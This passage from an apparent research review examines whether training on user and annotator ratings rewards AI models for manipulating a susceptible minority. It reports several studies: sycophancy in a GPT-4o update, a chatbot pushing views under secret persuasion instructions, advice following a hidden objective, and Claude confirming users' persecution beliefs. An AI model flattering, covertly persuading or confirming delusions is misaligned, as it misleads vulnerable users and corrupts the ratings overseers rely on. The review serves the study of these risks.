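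Jiang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o gave people advice while following a hidden objective. The advice multiplied their odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. If users in real training responded this way, their ratings would do little to discourage manipulation.

### Training on real users' reactions

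In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love" reactions that real users left on replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions from the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot.

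The version trained most strongly for reactions received 28% more reactions than the ordinary version, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its replies became more cheerful. It also said goodbye too often, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn.

The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model may have learned to behave differently in emotional conversations, where users may also be more vulnerable. But a model that became more cheerful in every conversation could produce the same pattern if people like cheerfulness more in emotional ones.

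About one message in a thousand received a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues don't report how many people gave those hearts, so a small group could account for most of the increase, or it could be spread widely. To look for targeting, Meta would have to check whether the model had changed its behaviour more with some users than with others in similar conversations.

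OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added users' thumbs ratings to training, had a more visible effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company soon withdrew the update and said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

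The update did well in most of OpenAI's pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good results. User ratings may therefore have contributed to the problem and then made it harder to notice. However, OpenAI had made several changes at once and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

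OpenAI describes the episode as a general change in the model and gives no evidence that the model learned to treat susceptible people differently. The company does say that stored memories of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that they do so broadly.

OpenAI recognised the problem within about three days, but the model was already in wide use by then. If the update had flattered only 2% of users, average ratings and usage would hardly have changed, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

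## Do the studies reach the most susceptible people?

The studies probably don't reliably reach the most susceptible people. Persuasion trials measure effects well, but only on people who volunteer for research and finish it. Records of real chatbot use include people in serious distress, but without a control group they can't show how much a model influenced anyone. The best field experiment so far suggests that a large susceptible group is unlikely among everyday users, at least for political opinions, but it can't rule out a group of 1% or 2%.

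### How trials lose people

Few of the people researchers invite end up in the results. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment on hidden persuasion. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. They randomly assigned 3,160 of those who enrolled, nearly all of those who had been active enough, and 2,566 answered the main questions at the end. Of those assigned, 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. Voter records don't show how easily someone is persuaded, so nobody can check whether the sample was typical in that respect.

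Long studies also lose participants. For the Talk2AI project, Carrillo and colleagues first invited 2,545 Italians aged 18 to 69, and 814 people finished all four weeks. (The researchers report 2,644 registrations, more than the initial invitations, and don't explain the difference.) Each week, participants had to complete ten turns of conversation and write at least 50 words of feedback. Someone who was ill, exhausted or uncomfortable with writing would have been less likely to finish.

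Researchers then remove participants who seem careless. Carrillo and colleagues dropped anyone who gave the same answer to all 24 items of a questionnaire. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations and removed 19 of these people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Such checks reduce noise, but they could also remove people who believe everything a chatbot writes, because their answers can look much like those of people who aren't reading.

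Ethical rules exclude other susceptible people. In a pilot on their platform, Velez and colleagues told a chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, but to stop as soon as a user showed signs of distress. This was right, but it meant the pilot couldn't measure how distressed people respond to persuasion, even if some took part.

Most trials also consist of one short conversation, so someone who is persuaded only after weeks of long conversations would look resistant.

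Differences in who joins and finishes a study could distort the results in either direction. Suppose that 2% of a population is susceptible. If susceptible people are half as likely as others to join and finish a study, they make up about 1% of its participants. But people who trust AI may be more eager than others to join a study about chatbots. If susceptible people are twice as likely to take part, they make up nearly 4%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it only makes the treated and control groups resemble each other.

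### What a thousand participants can't rule out

Even a perfectly representative study can miss rare extreme changes. If the true rate of such changes is p, the chance that none of n participants shows one is (1 − p)^n. If none does, the highest rate compatible with that result at the usual 95% level is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). With 1,000 participants and no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

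| True rate | Chance that 1,000 people include no cases | People needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 0.01% | 300 |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 900 |
| 1 in 1,300 | 46% | 3,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |

The limit applies only to the kind of people who finish the study. If susceptible people are a fifth as likely as others to finish, a limit of 0.3% among participants corresponds to a limit of about 1.5% in the population.

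The table's figures also depend on researchers being able to recognise a case. Ratings fluctuate even without persuasion, so researchers have to show that large changes are more common in the treated group than in the control group. Suppose the ratings of 1% of untreated people rise by 40 points through ordinary fluctuation, and the conversation causes such a rise in one more person in 1,300. A study would need about 270,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average effect wouldn't reveal these people either, because a 50-point rise in each of them would increase it by only 0.04 points.

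The largest persuasion trials have tens of thousands of participants, so they probably include a few dozen people this unusual, if such people enroll at the same rate as everyone else. But each participant has only one conversation, so researchers can't distinguish these people from random variation in the results.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Companies that run chatbots can look for rare cases among people who never join a trial. The main example is an analysis published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really the user's own, or with actions that went against the user's values. They also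 recorded four circumstances that might make this more likely, such as a personal crisis. Anthropic gives the following rates for severe cases in its summary of the research:

| What the researchers looked for | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The model confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the model's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
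| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user has no sense of identity without the model | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | The user can't get through a day without the model | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the model as an authority | The user submits to it completely | 1 in 3,900 |

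To protect privacy, the researchers had models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations where these problems were very unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category.

In a test against human ratings, Opus came within one level of the human more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". Small errors also matter more when cases are this rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

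Distorted beliefs usually arose when Claude agreed with something the user already suspected, and less often when it made things up. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched or persecuted. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the stories grew over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. These users resemble the gameable users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Those simulated users rewarded a model for approving of what they already wanted to do. Some of the real users may also be very easy to persuade of new things, but the analysis didn't test that.

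The 1 in 1,300 figure is a share of conversations, and the share of users affected could be very different. Suppose every user has 100 conversations. If each affected user has one severe conversation, 7.7% of users are affected, but if each has 50, the share is 0.15%. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so which is closer to the truth can't be determined from their data.

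The researchers also mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Some users cut off relationships or sent messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who act on a chatbot's advice don't always come back to report what happened.

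Even these cases don't show what Claude caused. Someone who thinks a relative is spying on them might have confronted the relative anyway, and there was no control group to show how often people do so without Claude. The vulnerability figure describes a user's circumstances, not how much a model can influence them. Signs that users had been affected were more common in conversations with more vulnerable people, but the same model judged both vulnerability and effects from the same text, which could exaggerate the link.

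### How these users rate their conversations

The most important result for training comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, often because the user expressed regret. But ratings stayed above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who don't realise that a model has misled them have no reason to mark it down, so their ratings would reward the model for misleading them.

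This comparison also has weaknesses. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. People may also give higher ratings in personal conversations whatever the model writes. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within different subject areas, which makes that explanation less likely, but they couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

They also tested whether a reward model would favour such replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a harmful reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. Picking from more replies did not much change the share of harmful ones. So this reward model didn't show the preference for such replies that users appeared to have, but it did little to filter them out either.

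### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues had the control group that the Claude analysis lacked, and it followed people for much longer than most trials. The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user chose it, Claude Sonnet 5. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they could get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks:

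- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone;
- 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot;
- 632 people had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The chatbot had secret instructions to add a sentence or two about basic income where it fit naturally, at most once per conversation. Participants knew they might encounter persuasive material, but not its topic. They earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

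Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

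The hidden persuasion was weak partly because people saw so little of it. Four in ten people in that group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. When the chatbot mentioned it, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received the intended argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations (0 to 0.136).

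People who trusted the service before the experiment moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who didn't moved by 0.021, but chance could easily produce a gap that large (p = 0.38). Based on the published figures, the true effect on the trusting group could be anywhere from about 0.05 smaller to 0.13 larger than the effect on the others. The effect was also larger among the heaviest users of the service, but most of the differences among the 17 preregistered subgroups were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

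Another result counts against the idea that frequent exposure makes heavy users much easier to persuade. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities to persuade them the chatbot would get. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views didn't shift any further.

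### Does this rule out a susceptible minority?

If nobody moved away from the chatbot's position, an average shift of at most 0.069 standard deviations means that at most 7% of participants can have moved toward it by a full standard deviation, or about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. If a fifth of participants had moved that far, the average would have been at least 0.2. Among people who received the argument because of their assignment, the equivalent limit is about 14%.

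But if 2% of people had moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else had, the average shift would have been 0.02 standard deviations, which fits the results well. The susceptible group could also be larger than these limits imply if other people moved the opposite way. Some participants did notice something, since those who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it.

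The experiment is less reassuring about evaluators than about voters. The chatbot had few chances to mention basic income, but a model trying to make its own work look good has one in every answer. Evaluators also give their ratings straight away. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. That comparison wasn't planned in advance, and people who had such conversations may differ from those who didn't.

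Another of the researchers' tests suggests the opposite. They took messages that the chatbot had answered with a hidden argument, generated openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and scored both with a public reward model. The replies with hidden arguments scored higher in 67% of pairs. Training on ratings might therefore discourage a model from pushing political views openly, though it could still favour subtler persuasion. They didn't compare either kind of reply with an ordinary one that made no argument.

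### How much do paid raters differ?

Paid annotators probably resemble trial participants more than they resemble the most vulnerable Claude users. Many persuasion trials recruit through Prolific, as did PRISM, a large public dataset of ratings. But unlike trial participants, company annotators do the same work for weeks or months and may lose their jobs if their ratings look wrong.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may bias raters in the same direction, and that checking whether they agree with each other won't remove this bias. If all the raters are tired and accept confident answers without checking them, their agreement will look like a sign of quality.

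Preference datasets show that raters' preferences differ a lot. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with 21 models and rate the answers from 1 to 100. People disagreed even when they had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others. The ranking of the models also changed considerably depending on which 100 people the researchers sampled.

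The DICES data allow an even cleaner comparison. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, so differences between raters can't come from some of them having seen worse conversations. But neither dataset measures persuasion. Two people who disagree about whether a conversation is safe may just have different standards.

Some of the disagreement also comes from inconsistency in each person's own judgments. Two years after the original study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the 1,500 participants to compare four models. Participants rated and ranked the models at the end of each set of conversations. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time, even though they made both judgments in the same sitting.

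The follow-up also suggests that most of the preferences a model learns from ratings are shared by many people. Participants rated a model trained on everyone's earlier ratings 4.3 points higher than the original model, on a 100-point scale. A version that also adapted to each person's own earlier ratings gained only another 1.5 points. Both kinds of training made the model more sycophantic. Participants tended to rate sycophantic replies higher, by about 2.3 points for each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale, after controlling for length and other features of the replies.

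That average could again hide a few people who strongly prefer flattery. The statistical model allowed some participants to give higher ratings overall, but it assumed that sycophancy raised everyone's ratings by the same amount. Each participant rated four models in each of four sets of conversations, so the data might support a rough estimate of how much the effect of sycophancy varies from person to person.

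Other research looks at which answers attract agreement without examining who is more likely to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the replies raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, though, and the preference was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Whether the data favoured agreement depended on the subject, whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user seemed to other views, and how the ratings were collected.

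Removing unreliable raters can change the results considerably. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed PRISM and another dataset and found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters may have no settled view, and people with low prior certainty should be easier to persuade. Dropping them might therefore make a company's ratings harder to manipulate, but it might also remove the people a researcher's study was meant to find.

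No study appears to have measured persuasion effects person by person among working annotators. Wen and colleagues probably came closest when they counted how many evaluators made more mistakes after a model's training, but they recruited those evaluators for the experiment.

### A study that could find the tail

A company could run the missing study with its own annotators. With their consent, it could hide the test answers among their normal work. Over several months, each annotator would judge 200 answers with known faults, mixed with a larger number of good ones. Each faulty answer would come with either a plain or a persuasive explanation, chosen at random. Each annotator would see an answer only once, but other annotators would see it with the other explanation, so the answers in the two conditions would be equally difficult on average.

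The difference between an annotator's approval rates for the two kinds of explanation would estimate how much persuasive writing sways that person. With 100 faulty answers for each kind of explanation, the standard error would be 6 or 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish someone whose approval rate rises from 30% to 80% from someone whose rate rises only to 35%. If everyone's true rise were 5 points, about one person in 1,000 would still appear to rise by 25 or more by chance. The company should therefore retest the people with the largest estimates on new answers, and consider them susceptible only if their approval rates show a large rise again.

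Estimating a susceptible share of 2% to within 1 percentage point would take about 750 annotators. Finding one person of a type that makes up 1 in 1,300 would take about 3,900, more than many companies employ. The researchers would have to report how many people declined, dropped out or failed quality checks, and give the results with and without those who failed the checks. They should also repeat some answers weeks apart, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, to measure how often people disagree with themselves. Annotators would need a promise that they wouldn't lose their jobs because of their results, or the most worried might refuse to take part.

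Studies of ordinary users need a different design, because some users may be in a crisis and deliberately misleading them would be wrong. A company could make the model safer for a random half of users, for example by having it question doubtful claims more often. If some users rate the safer version much lower than similar users rate the ordinary one, training on their ratings would reward the less careful behaviour. The company would have to follow users across conversations and ask them for ratings regularly, because people click thumbs up or down too rarely to show much about any one person. It should also ask some of them later what they believe and whether they regret anything they did, since a high rating can come from someone who was helped or someone who hasn't yet noticed a mistake.
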